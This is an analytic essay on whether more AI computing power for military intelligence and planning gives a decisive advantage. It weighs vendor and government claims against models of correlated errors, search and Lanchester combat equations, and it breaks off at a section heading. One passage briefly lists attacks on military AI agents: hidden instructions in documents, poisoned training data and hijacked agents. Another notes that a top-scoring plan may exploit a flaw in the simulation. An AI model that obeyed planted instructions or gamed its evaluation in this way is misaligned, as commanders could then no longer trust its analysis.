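# Does More Analytic Computing Power Give a Decisive Military Advantage?

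## The claim that more AI analysts win wars, and the steps it depends on

Armed forces employ large staffs to study photographs, intercepted messages and field reports, work out where the enemy is and what it is likely to do next, and propose targets and plans to commanders. AI systems now do a growing share of this work. Because a computer can run many copies of an AI model at once, some writers have begun to treat a country's computing power as a measure of how much analysis its military can do, and they expect the country that can do the most analysis to beat its rivals in war.

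*Analytic compute* is the computing power used to run AI that interprets data and advises on decisions, not the power used to train the AI beforehand. An *AI analyst* is one running copy of a model doing work that a human intelligence analyst or staff officer would otherwise do.

### The claim and the people who make it

The clearest version of this claim is in *Cheap AI is causing a power shift in the world’s militaries* (2025), an article by the investor and author Rohit Krishnan for the online magazine Freethink. Krishnan begins by imagining an AI at the Pentagon that simultaneously orders a radar near Kaliningrad destroyed and 20 container ships rerouted. A brigadier approves the first order and a finance chief the second within four seconds, and about $1,000 of rented computing has done analysis that used to cost millions in working hours. Krishnan argues that the number of AI analysts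 a military can have "will be directly proportional to the amount of compute it can get", and that whoever makes the most use of cheap AI "will have a decisive advantage". He also expects the lead to widen by itself, because data from one generation of drones trains the next, and AI helps to design the chips that make AI cheaper.

One of those sentences is about how much computing a military has and the other is about how much it uses AI, and a country could own the most chips and still use them badly. The word "cheap" also weakens the conclusion, because if $1,000 buys what used to cost millions, the enemy can spend $1,000 too. Krishnan himself expects private groups with cloud accounts to get analytical tools that only states used to have. Since a low price alone gives nobody an edge, a military would have to run far more analysis than the other side or act on it better.

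As evidence that the change has begun, Krishnan cites three timings: about a dozen seconds from sensor to shooter in NATO trials of Maven, Palantir's targeting software; under 30 seconds to approve AI-assisted strikes in a 2025 US Army exercise; and about 90 seconds from detection to strike for a rival system from the arms company Anduril. These speeds are impressive, but they don't show whether the faster side won.

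Scale AI, which sells AI data and software to businesses and governments, makes a grander version of the case in *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026). Dan Tadross and Jared Jonker write that the first nation to build AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence) fully into its military decisions "will shape the course of the 21st century". They argue that the United States can "enlist" millions of these agents, and they compare the side that has them to a chess player who makes three moves to the opponent's one. Scale AI has a financial interest in this argument. It holds the prototype contract for Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to put AI agents into war planning, and the paper urges officials and Congress to turn such prototypes into permanently funded programmes. Tadross and Jonker repeat the chess comparison in a blog post, *Securing America’s Decision Advantage*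 (2026), on a page that ends by inviting readers to talk to the sales team.

Scale AI could be right even though it sells this kind of product, and its longer paper is more candid than most sales literature. In it, Scale AI calls the standard measures of AI reliability immature and describes ways to fool such products. It also says the main obstacle is the Pentagon's habits and procurement rather than technology, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the number of analysts is determined by the number of chips.

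Governments have taken up similar language. In its January strategy, the US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, counted AI computing among America's "core asymmetric advantages" and promised to expand the department's access to it. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" and gave officials 90 days to draw up a roadmap for access to advanced computing. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) proposes measuring national power partly by the computing power available to field AI agents. Chinese military writers also regard real-time computing as essential to future war, according to *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* by the US research organisation CNA, though many of them, following Marxist and Maoist teaching, still expect people to be the decisive factor.

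### What a military analyst does, and how much of it AI now does

Frank Whitworth, a former director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles imagery and maps for the US government, described the agency's work to the Council on Foreign Relations as targeting, warning and safety of navigation. An imagery analyst searches satellite pictures for, say, a missile launcher that was not there yesterday. A signals analyst does something similar with intercepted communications, and other analysts combine the sources. In Iraq, from 2007, the US National Security Agency ran a system that combined intercepts with satellite images, material from raids and reports from the ground. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026), published in the US military journal Joint Force Quarterly, recounts that the system got information to troops in hours or minutes instead of days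 or weeks.

Once analysts have found possible targets, targeting staff choose which are worth striking and with what. Planning staff work over longer periods. They draw up several possible courses of action, test them in war games or simulations, and give the commander a choice. The American planning procedure has seven steps and can take two years for a theatre-wide operation.

Of the steps in this chain, AI has advanced furthest in looking through images. Michele Bredenkamp (2026), the current director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told a House subcommittee in April that her analysts use computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to detect objects automatically. She also said the agency's data intake will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. The NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* also credits its Maven models with pointing analysts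 towards unusual activity in near real time. Some finished products now reach readers with no analyst involved. The agency marks them with a notice that they have "not been touched by human hands", Whitworth said in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*.

The next step is targeting. Whitworth reported that one unit's targeting cell had cut the time from sensing to engagement from hours to minutes in an exercise, and that Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Planning was the least mature step at the start of 2026. Two US commands were testing Thunderforge, whose agents are meant to set up and rerun simulations that otherwise need specialists. Scale AI described plans that update themselves from live sensor data as a future capability. The South China Morning Post reported that the Chinese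 military's newspaper has since called the war in Iran the first to use AI through the whole cycle, from intelligence analysis to assessing results.

AI analysts therefore exist and do real work. The dispute is over what happens when one side has many more of them.

### Three sizes of advantage

"Advantage" can mean three things of increasing size. The smallest is better terms in an engagement, where one side sees first, shoots first and loses fewer people. The next is a won campaign, in which a force takes or holds its objectives over weeks or months. The largest is the power to impose a settlement because the enemy can no longer refuse one. Germany won its campaign in France in 1940 but still could not impose terms on Britain. Krishnan names a *decisive advantage*, the kind that settles a war's outcome, but his timings bear on the smallest kind.

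Some writers on advanced AI predict a larger advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought that expects the first country to build superintelligent AI to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning overwhelming military and economic dominance over the rest of the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the paper, thinks such a lead would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". People in this school mostly expect the dominance to come from new weapons and self-accelerating AI research. A military could have a very large number of competent AI analysts without any of these, so this prediction and the claim that more AI analysts win wars need separate evidence.

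### The four steps

Between a data centre and a won war, the claim needs four things to be true:

1. More analytic compute buys more AI analysts.
2. More AI analysts give better judgement.
3. Better judgement gives more combat power.
4. More combat power decides the war.

**Compute into analysts.** If *C* is a military's analytic compute and *c* is the compute that one running copy of a model needs, the number of analysts is *N* = *C*/*c*. Doubling *C* doubles *N* only if *c* stays fixed, and *c* varies. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), points out that models can now spend more computing on reasoning before they answer, and that many tasks they fail at low effort become possible at high effort. The same chips can therefore run many quick analysts or a few slow, careful ones. A rival with better algorithms has a smaller *c* and needs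 fewer chips. Grossman and Goldman give the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built roughly competitive models at what was probably a fraction of American costs.

Chips also need data, networks and people who will act on the results. Whichever of these currently limits output is the *binding constraint*, and adding more of anything else doesn't help until that constraint eases. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a diner at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Grossman and Goldman list computing infrastructure as one of four parts of what they call analytic superiority. The others are models, their deployment in operations, and a strategy for choosing among uses. They would rather have a good-enough model in service than a better one in the laboratory.

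The claim assumes that the amount of analysis a military produces is proportional to the number of chips it has. Testing this requires evidence on whether militaries with more chips get more analysis done in wartime. The assumption fails if the extra chips sit idle, or if a rival with half as many produces as much analysis of the same quality.

The standard worry about turning more analysts into better judgement is *diminishing returns*, where each further unit of an input adds less to the result than the one before. Suppose a set of images contains 100 camouflaged vehicles, and each analyst finds half of those that everyone before has missed. One analyst finds 50, two find 75, four find about 94, and eight find more than 99. Going from one analyst to two adds 25 vehicles, but a country that runs eight analysts against its rival's four uses twice the compute to find only about six more.

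The example also poses a problem for the sceptic, because the rival overlooks about six vehicles while the country with eight analysts usually overlooks none. The value of the last few analysts therefore depends on what they are looking for, since missing six supply trucks hardly matters but missing six nuclear missile launchers could matter a great deal.

The example also assumes that each new analyst can spot what the others missed, which copies of a single model may not do. Scale AI recounts that in 2020 the Pentagon tried computer vision on perimeter security cameras. The models matched or beat human operators in bright daylight and full darkness, but did much worse at dawn and dusk, when they received less data. A thousand more copies watching the same feed at dusk would have had the same limited data. Pruet and colleagues estimated that AI chips in the United States could already produce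 several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written contain. They judged in February 2026 that output on that scale had not yet changed the foundations of national power, because models were not capable enough or because people had not found the right way to use them. They list as an open question how far computing power for running AI will shape military advantage.

Scale AI sensibly suggests testing planning staffs that have AI agents against staffs that don't. Krishnan's claim needs a harder test that compares ten, a hundred and a thousand agents on the same problem, because some agents could beat none even if the thousandth added little. The step holds if scores keep rising with the number of agents, but if they level off early, extra compute adds little judgement.

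**Judgement into combat power.** Combat power is a force's capacity to destroy the enemy and to take or hold ground. Suppose 200 of the Army's 1,000 decisions an hour pick out a target, but the guns in range can engage only 60. Better analysis can help choose the best 60, but it cannot produce the other 140 strikes. A contest between forces with equal weapons and unequal information would confirm this step if the better-informed side reliably destroyed more for each loss of its own. Faster decisions with no change in losses or in ground held would count against it.

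**Combat power into victory.** A country can gain combat power without winning the war, as Scale AI's own account of Ukraine shows. The company writes that Ukraine has thwarted a stronger enemy by fielding new technology faster than Russia could develop countermeasures, and that the result is an essentially frozen front line. Ukraine gained a lot of fighting strength, but no settlement followed. Support for this step would have to come from wars in which an information advantage made the loser accept terms. Wars in which the better-informed side kept winning engagements but still fought on for years, or lost, would weaken it.

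### An enemy who reacts

All four steps have to hold against an enemy who is trying to break them. The enemy's most obvious response is to buy AI analysts too, in which case only the difference between the two sides counts. It can also attack the supply of computing, and *AI Sovereignty* notes that data centres have already become targets. To attack the AI's judgement, Scale AI lists hiding instructions in documents that an agent reads, poisoning training data before the system enters service, hijacking agents that can task sensors or draft orders, and using physical decoys. Grossman and Goldman warn that an adversary can attack every stage between the raw data and the working system. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report summarised by the MIT Security Studies Program, treats hiding against finding as one of four basic contests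 that AI could affect, so a side that gets better at finding targets should expect its enemy to get better at hiding them.

Rong and Hu (2025), in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an article in the Chinese military's newspaper, grant that very capable AI would reduce miscalculation, but they think it would also add a new "artificial intelligence fog" and might make commanders overconfident enough to gamble. An enemy who understands this has a reason to let the AI analysts be right for a while, so that commanders trust them too much. Trials cannot test for these dangers unless the opposing force is free to hide, jam and lie instead of following a script, however well the analysts do in them.

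## How much better analysis gets as computing power is added

### How many AI analysts the chips could run

In the formula *N* = *C*/*c*, both the chips' total output and one analyst's needs can be measured in *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that AI models produce. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimates that a leading agent writes about 100 tokens a second, or 100 × 3,600 × 160 = 57.6 million tokens in a human working month of 160 hours. On this basis, the world's chips could support only about 6.8 million AI workers in early 2026 if providers kept half their capacity free for busy periods.

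Chipmakers are adding to that total quickly. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses memory chip shipments to estimate how many AI processors the industry could build from 2025 through 2027, then multiplies that by the number of agents each processor could run. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, these processors could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the strongest models. Because agents can work all 168 hours of the week, they could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees working about 40 hours a week. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model.

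The choice of model therefore changes the number of analysts by a factor of between 11 and 58. The difference between the two leading countries' chips is smaller, at roughly seven to one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Raw chip figures are also a poor guide to the capacity to run agents. That capacity grew 4.6-fold worldwide over one year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

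Other divisors give very different answers. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's gives about 100,000 workers. That is about 1/500 of the estimate in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which uses a different method. Li and Bye also caution that they count hours of work, and that the quality of the work varies.

Armed forces own only a small part of these chips. But suppose the United States could assign seven AI analysts to each military problem for every one China assigned. How much better would its analysis be?

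### Copies that make the same mistakes

Say that *n* AI analysts each estimate how many tanks are hiding in a forest, and the commander takes the average. Let *s*² be the variance of one analyst's error, meaning its average squared size if the analysts don't lean systematically high or low. Let *r* be the correlation between any two analysts' errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake. The variance of the average is then

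*s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

The formula comes from the variance of the sum of the analysts' errors, which contains *n* terms of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rs*², one for each ordered pair of analysts. Averaging the errors divides this variance by *n*². Adding analysts shrinks (1 − *r*)/*n* towards zero but does not change *r*.

If *r* is 0.3, ten analysts bring the variance down to 0.37*s*², a thousand bring it to just over 0.30*s*², and no number can bring it below 0.30*s*². Since *n* independent analysts would have a variance of *s*²/*n*, unlimited copies are worth 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent analysts. Seven hundred American analysts would be worth 3.32 independent ones, and a hundred Chinese analysts would be worth 3.26.

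So a lot depends on the real value of *r*. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, which had more answer choices, the rate across 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

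Those agreement rates aren't *r*, so they can't be used directly in the formula. The closest estimate of *r* comes from a third test, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Their errors, measured as differences from human ratings, had a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair of models. The table shows how many independent analysts a group is worth at that correlation and at 0.3.

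| Number of copies | Worth if *r* = 0.3 | Worth if *r* = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Unlimited | 3.3 | 1.5 |

I would not rely heavily on the 0.65 figure. Matching people to jobs is subjective, so any quirk of the human rater looks like a mistake that every model shares, which pushes the figure up. But the figure comes from different models, and copies of a single model probably share even more mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, including models from different companies, so the problem may get worse as AI improves.

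The same problem arises when one AI checks another. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used strong models to mark the answers of weaker ones, the strong models marked too generously because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. In a simulation, 20 firms each screened the same applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. Around 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were presumably poor matches, so shared error doesn't account for the whole gap. Still, if one model fails to detect a disguised missile launcher, other models may well miss it too.

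A military can lower *r* by giving each analyst different evidence. Two copies of the same model are less likely to make the same errors if one reads radar images and the other reads intercepted radio messages. Using added compute to read a new source should therefore improve analysis more than using it to reread an old one, provided that the military has a new source.

### Teams that divide the work

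Agents can also split up a task instead of all doing the same one. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Of its six tests, financial analysis is the closest to an intelligence analyst's job. The best type of team succeeded 63% of the time on that test, against 35% for a lone agent, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could research regulatory news while another read company filings and a third studied operations, and a coordinator combined their findings.

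But on planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every type of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients and crafted the item. A team assigned the lookup and an inventory check to separate agents, which neither task needed, and used up its budget on messages. Across all the tests, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%.

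Using a team of agents mostly stopped helping once a single agent could succeed about 45% of the time. The number of agents had no statistically clear effect of its own, and more capable models did better however the agents were arranged. But these patterns explain only a little over a third of the variation in results, and the strongest models tested were GPT-5 and its contemporaries, which newer models have since passed.

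A bigger reason for caution is that Kim, Gu and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget, so larger teams had less compute per agent. Krishnan's claim is about a military that buys more compute, which could give every agent a full budget. Even then, compute use per agent can rise as teams grow. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent in its software projects was lowest at around eight agents and rose beyond that.

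For intelligence work, the useful distinction is probably between many separate questions and one question whose parts depend on each other. Watching 500 airfields divides into 500 separate jobs, so 500 agents are much more useful than 50. Predicting how an enemy will react to a landing is closer to the Minecraft case, since each guess depends on the guesses before it.

### Searching what nobody has looked at

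Counting airfields is a kind of search, and the mathematics of search goes back to the hunt for submarines in the Second World War. Bernard Koopman, a mathematician who worked on that problem for the US Navy, derived a formula for searchers who cover an area at random:

chance of detection = 1 − e^(−effort)

Effort here is the total area the searchers sweep, counting overlaps, divided by the area they have to search. The formula holds if each small addition of effort finds the same fraction of the targets still hidden. An effort of 1 finds 63% of the targets, 2 finds 86%, 3 finds 95% and 4 finds 98%. The earlier example of a hundred camouflaged vehicles follows the same curve. Each analyst spots half of the vehicles that remain, which corresponds to an effort of 0.69 per analyst.

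What a lead of seven to one is worth depends on where the two countries stand on the curve.

| China's effort | China finds | US effort | US finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.7 | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 7 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 95% | 21 | nearly 100% |

When both sides can examine only a little of what they collect, a side with seven times the computing power finds five times as many targets. Once the weaker side can go over everything three times, the stronger side finds about 5% more targets.

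Supporters of the claim have a good case that real militaries are near the top row. In 2017 Robert Cardillo, then the NGA's director, said it would take eight million imagery analysts to examine by hand all the commercial satellite imagery he expected over the next 20 years. No agency could hire that many, so human analysts would leave most of the imagery unexamined, and AI could read a good deal of it. AI analysts can also divide an archive so that no two of them open the same picture, rather than searching at random. The first full pass then finds targets in proportion to the compute they use.

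I see two problems. Human analysts already look first where they expect to find something, so the unexamined data contains a lot of empty sea and desert, and the hundredth terabyte will usually yield less than the first. The formula also assumes that each look is an independent chance to find the target. If a model can't recognise a vehicle under a certain kind of netting, looking again won't help.

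### More data and better judgement

Analysts have to work out what information means as well as find it. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), the CIA veteran Richards Heuer describes an experiment by the psychologist Paul Slovic. Slovic showed eight people experienced at predicting horse races a list of 88 facts about a horse's past performance, such as the weight it had carried. Each chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 facts he considered most useful. Slovic then gave them real data on 40 past races, with nothing to identify the horses, and they predicted each race four times, with more of their chosen facts each time.

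Extra data made no significant difference to the eight handicappers' accuracy on average. Three got worse as they received more, two got better and three stayed the same. All eight became steadily more confident. Their confidence roughly matched their accuracy when they had five facts, but they were much too confident when they had 40.

This was a small study, and each handicapper got the facts he most wanted first, so the later ones were bound to matter less. A computer can also weigh 40 variables more consistently than a person. Heuer thought that when analysts broadly agree on what to measure, as with a division's combat readiness, accuracy depends mainly on how complete and correct the data are. He thought predictions of what a foreign leader will do depend more on the analyst's view of how that leader thinks, and an analyst whose view is wrong may fit new facts into it. If he was right,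 extra AI analysts should help much more with readiness and location than with intentions.

More copies could also raise a commander's confidence more than the evidence justifies. Ten AI analysts whose errors have a correlation of 0.65 provide about as much evidence as one and a half independent analysts, but their agreement looks like ten separate confirmations.

The returns to added analysis may rise at first. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (1984) that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information is worth nothing, so if information is ever to become valuable, its value must rise faster later. Suppose a general must guard either a northern valley or a southern one, and initially puts the chance of an attack in the north at 60%. His analysts work independently, and each is right 55% of the time. If one reports "south",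 the north is still the likelier route, by 55% to 45%, so the general ignores him. If a second agrees, the odds are almost even, with the north still slightly ahead. Only if a third also agrees should the general guard the south. One or two analysts would therefore leave his chance of guarding the right valley at 60%, while three would raise it to 61.2% and five to 62.4%.

This supports Krishnan's side of the argument. A military with too little analysis to change any decision could get nothing from its first purchases of compute and a lot from later ones. The returns can't keep increasing, however, because the general can't be right more than 100% of the time. Hector Chade and Edward Schlee (2002) showed that Radner and Stiglitz's result needs fairly restrictive conditions. The example also depends on the analysts being independent. If all three always make the same mistakes, the second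 and third reports add no information, and the general should stay in the north whatever the analysts report.

### Better models and longer thinking

A military can also use better models instead of running more copies of the same one. A better model may recognise a vehicle hidden under netting that a million copies of the old model would miss.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on a hard multiple-choice exam. Ten times as much training compute raised the log-odds of the score (the logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones) by 0.79. With ten times the compute, a model that got half its answers right would reach about 69%, and a model at 90% would reach about 95%. The gain in points is smaller near the top,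 but going from 90% to 95% halves the number of mistakes, which may be what a commander cares about.

Among the best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance, and the compute behind the top model grew about 5,000-fold over the period. Methods mattered more among weaker models. The compute major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold in about two years. These figures suggest that a country with fewer chips would struggle to lead but could reach last year's level with relatively little compute.

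Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gives a different account of recent models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and he notes that public estimates of training compute have typically been too high. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two accounts cover different periods, which may explain part of the disagreement. Overestimates could also explain part of it, because a statistical analysis that assumes too much compute for the best models will attribute to compute some gains that came from better methods.

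The quality of each copy of an AI model is changing fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, looked at how well OpenAI's models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code before the later stages of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that this measure has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Code isn't satellite imagery, so the improvement may not carry over to a military analyst's work. But Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a country whose methods are a year behind needs about 13 times its rival's budget to match its analysis, and a country that is a year ahead can get by with far fewer chips.

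The results above concern training models, but a military uses analytic compute to run them. Games are useful for measuring the effect of running a model for longer because the winner is clear. Andy Jones trained programs to play the board game Hex and reported in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) that a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. He compared this to a contest in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. By that rule, a player with seven times its opponent's compute would win seven games out of eight. Jones also found that ten times more compute in training could replace about fifteen times more during play. Extra compute gave no advantage once both players played perfectly.

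The comparison with random numbers is the strongest argument I know for running a very large number of copies. Suppose AI analysts write many plans whose quality follows a bell curve. On average, the best of 10 plans is 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of 100 is 2.5 better, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 better. Each tenfold increase adds less, but the gains have no ceiling, unlike those from averaging. However, somebody has to recognise the best plan. A chess or Hex program finds out who won, but a planning staff can only test plans in its own simulation of the war, and the plan that scores highest out of 1,000 may be the one that exploits a flaw in the simulation.

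In chess, more thinking can make up for a smaller force. Doubling a program's thinking time has typically added about 50 to 100 points to its Elo rating, which is based on game results. That is enough to score 57–64% against the same program with half the time. The gain shrinks as thinking time increases. In 2016 the program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, and gave him a head start in each, such as an extra pawn. It drew three and won one. More recently, versions of Leela Chess Zero trained to play without a knight have beaten grandmasters in fast games.

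Against an equally strong program, though, a chess program that is missing a knight almost always loses, however much computing time it has. Its chances depend on its opponent making mistakes. Better analysis could therefore let a small force beat a larger one that fights badly, but it will do much less against a larger force that fights competently.

### Whether data and deployment matter more

Grossman and Goldman think militaries are competing for the wrong thing when they pursue the most powerful model. They note that language models became good at writing code partly because the internet holds an enormous amount of code and it is fairly easy to check whether a program works. Warfare has neither advantage. They call the shortage of good data on warfare "a fundamental limitation", and adding chips doesn't remove it.

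They also argue that good data can make up for a model's smaller size, since small specialised models often match or outperform large ones. They cite smaller models that found some of the same cybersecurity flaws as Anthropic's Mythos in the spring of 2026. They also cite a Second World War example that needed hardly any computing. British controllers used a simple rule called the Tizzy angle to steer fighters towards German bombers, which raised the interception rate to about 90% when they knew the bombers' altitude. The rule worked because radar supplied the data. On this view, the US Department of War's January strategy puts too much weight on computing and the latest models, and has no plan for choosing among uses.

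I find the point about data stronger than the one about deployment. A working model in the field is worth more than a better one in the lab, but that doesn't help compare two militaries that have both put their models to work. Computing could then matter more, because everything else is similar. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that if no country can keep its algorithms to itself, the competition shifts to who has the physical infrastructure and the people to use them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, similarly calls an edge in model performance "likely ephemeral" and expects the Pentagon to depend on commercial infrastructure at least as much as on commercial models.

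Grossman and Goldman finish with a thought experiment but don't say who would win. Blue uses the newest frontier models to advise its commanders and organise supplies for a distant war. Red puts "good enough" models on mobile phones and links nearby phones together, aiming to dominate the first 24 hours. Blue would have more computing and better models, but much of its analysis would depend on long-distance links that Red could jam or cut. If the links held, Blue could study evidence that no phone could process. If they failed, Blue's troops would have only the computing they had brought, and on the first day Red might have more AI analysts where the fighting was.

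## What combat equations say about the value of better information

Suppose Blue's extra computing gives it better analysis than Red. That matters in battle only if it can make up for something Blue lacks, such as tanks. For over a century, military analysts have compared the value of force size and effectiveness using the *Lanchester equations*, which calculate each side's rate of loss from the size and effectiveness of the opposing force. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked them out around the start of the First World War, and a Russian, M. Osipov, reached similar ones at about the same time. The basic equations leave out terrain, supply, morale and surprise, so they can't predict a war, but analysts can use them to estimate roughly how many troops better information is worth.

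### Why numbers count twice when both sides can aim

Let *B* and *R* be the numbers of Blue and Red units still fighting. Every unit can see the enemy and fires at a live target. In an hour, one Blue unit destroys *β* Red units and one Red unit destroys *ρ* Blue units. Each side's rate of loss then depends on how many enemies are shooting at it:

d*B*/d*t* = −*ρR*

d*R*/d*t* = −*βB*

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves *βB* d*B* = *ρR* d*R*. Integrating from the start of the battle, when the forces number *B*₀ and *R*₀, gives

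*β*(*B*₀² − *B*²) = *ρ*(*R*₀² − *R*²)

Under Lanchester's *square law*, the battle is a draw if both forces reach zero together, which happens when *βB*₀² = *ρR*₀². Otherwise the side with the larger product of effectiveness and squared numbers wins.

If 100 Blue units face 200 Red units, the squares of their numbers are 10,000 and 40,000, so each Blue unit must be four times as effective as a Red unit for Blue to draw. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) works through a case where Blue units are only three times as effective, with ratios chosen to resemble the 1943 tank battle of Kursk, and Red wins with half its units left.

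The squaring comes from the fact that a larger force both delivers more fire and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. Bellany, in *Fighting Asymmetric Wars* (2002), explains this with a thought experiment of Lanchester's. An army replaces its 1,000 riflemen with machine-gunners, each able to hit 25 times as many targets as a rifleman. It needs 200 gunners to draw with 1,000 enemy riflemen, rather than 40 (1,000 divided by 25). With 200 gunners, each has five rifles aimed at him, so he lasts a fifth as long as a rifleman and does five times the damage, not 25 times. Since both sides lose everyone, the gunners' loss exchange ratio is 5 to 1, from a weapon that is 25 times better.

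### Why numbers count once when neither side can

Two forces that cannot see each other can only fire into the ground where they think the enemy is. Each Blue unit then destroys a fixed fraction *g* of the Red force per hour, and each Red unit destroys a fraction *h* of the Blue force:

d*B*/d*t* = −*hRB*

d*R*/d*t* = −*gBR*

Dividing again gives d*B*/d*R* = *h*/*g*, which integrates to *g*(*B*₀ − *B*) = *h*(*R*₀ − *R*). The draw condition is now *gB*₀ = *hR*₀, with no squares, which analysts call the *linear law*. A force facing twice its own numbers needs only twice the effectiveness. Doubling an army still doubles its fire, but it also puts twice as many targets on the same ground for the enemy's shells. MacKay notes that *g* is inversely proportional to the area over which the enemy spreads out, so a force can protect itself by dispersing.

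Under these conditions Bellany's 40 machine-gunners do match the 1,000 riflemen. He concludes that a small, well-equipped army should keep its distance from a large, poorly equipped one. But he warns that wars fought at a distance use a lot of ammunition, tend to be indecisive, and depend more on good intelligence because it is easier to hit the wrong people.

### Intelligence that makes every weapon more effective

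The simplest way to put information into the equations is to let it raise *β*. Troops who know the enemy's location waste less time searching and choose better targets. If intelligence multiplies Blue's effectiveness by *k*, then under the square law Blue can draw with 1/√*k* times as many units as before.

Steve Coulson, a visiting fellow at Oxford University's Changing Character of War Centre (CCW), modelled the value of intelligence in *Lanchester Modelling of Intelligence in Combat*. According to the abstract in CCW's *Congratulations to Steve Coulson for publishing his new paper*, intelligence compensates for inferior numbers only in proportion to the square root of the relative advantage in intelligence, which is less than people commonly suppose. A side with four times its opponent's intelligence can make up for having half as many troops, and a side with a hundred times the intelligence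 can make up for having a tenth as many.

Coulson found that the time one side takes to defeat the other depends on the same square root. Differentiating the first aimed-fire equation and substituting the second gives d²*B*/d*t*² = *βρB*, so the pace of the battle depends on √(*βρ*), and quadrupling *β* doubles it. Coulson also extended the equations to forces that move, and his results suggest that fast attacks are less sensitive to intelligence than slow operations. If so, a side with worse analysis has a reason to attack quickly.

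Applying these equations to computing requires a rule that links compute to effectiveness, and nobody has measured one for a real army. As an illustration, assume that effectiveness grows as the square root of compute. Under the square law, the numerical disadvantage an army can offset grows as the square root of its lead in effectiveness, and therefore only as the fourth root of its lead in compute.

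| Compute lead | Gain in effectiveness | Enemy numerical advantage it offsets |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 1 | 2.6 times | 1.6 to 1 |
| 16 to 1 | 4 times | 2 to 1 |
| 81 to 1 | 9 times | 3 to 1 |

An enemy could cancel a 16-fold lead in computing by doubling its army. For a large country facing a small one, that may be cheaper than building data centres.

The search example suggests that extra compute could offset a somewhat larger disadvantage in numbers. In that example, seven times the compute found five times as many targets, as long as neither side could examine much. If effectiveness rose in proportion to targets found, that lead would offset a numerical disadvantage of 2.2 to 1. Once the side with less compute could find 95% of the targets, the lead would offset only about 1.03 to 1.

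AI analysts could also strengthen an army by freeing support troops to fight. MacKay considers an army that splits its troops between fighting and support, and assumes that fighters' effectiveness is proportional to the number of support troops per fighter. The army is then strongest with half its troops in support. If machines could do all the support work equally well, that half could fight too, and doubling the number of fighters would make the army four times as strong. But most support troops drive lorries, repair vehicles and treat the wounded, and AI analysts would replace only those who analyse information.

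### When the information arrives

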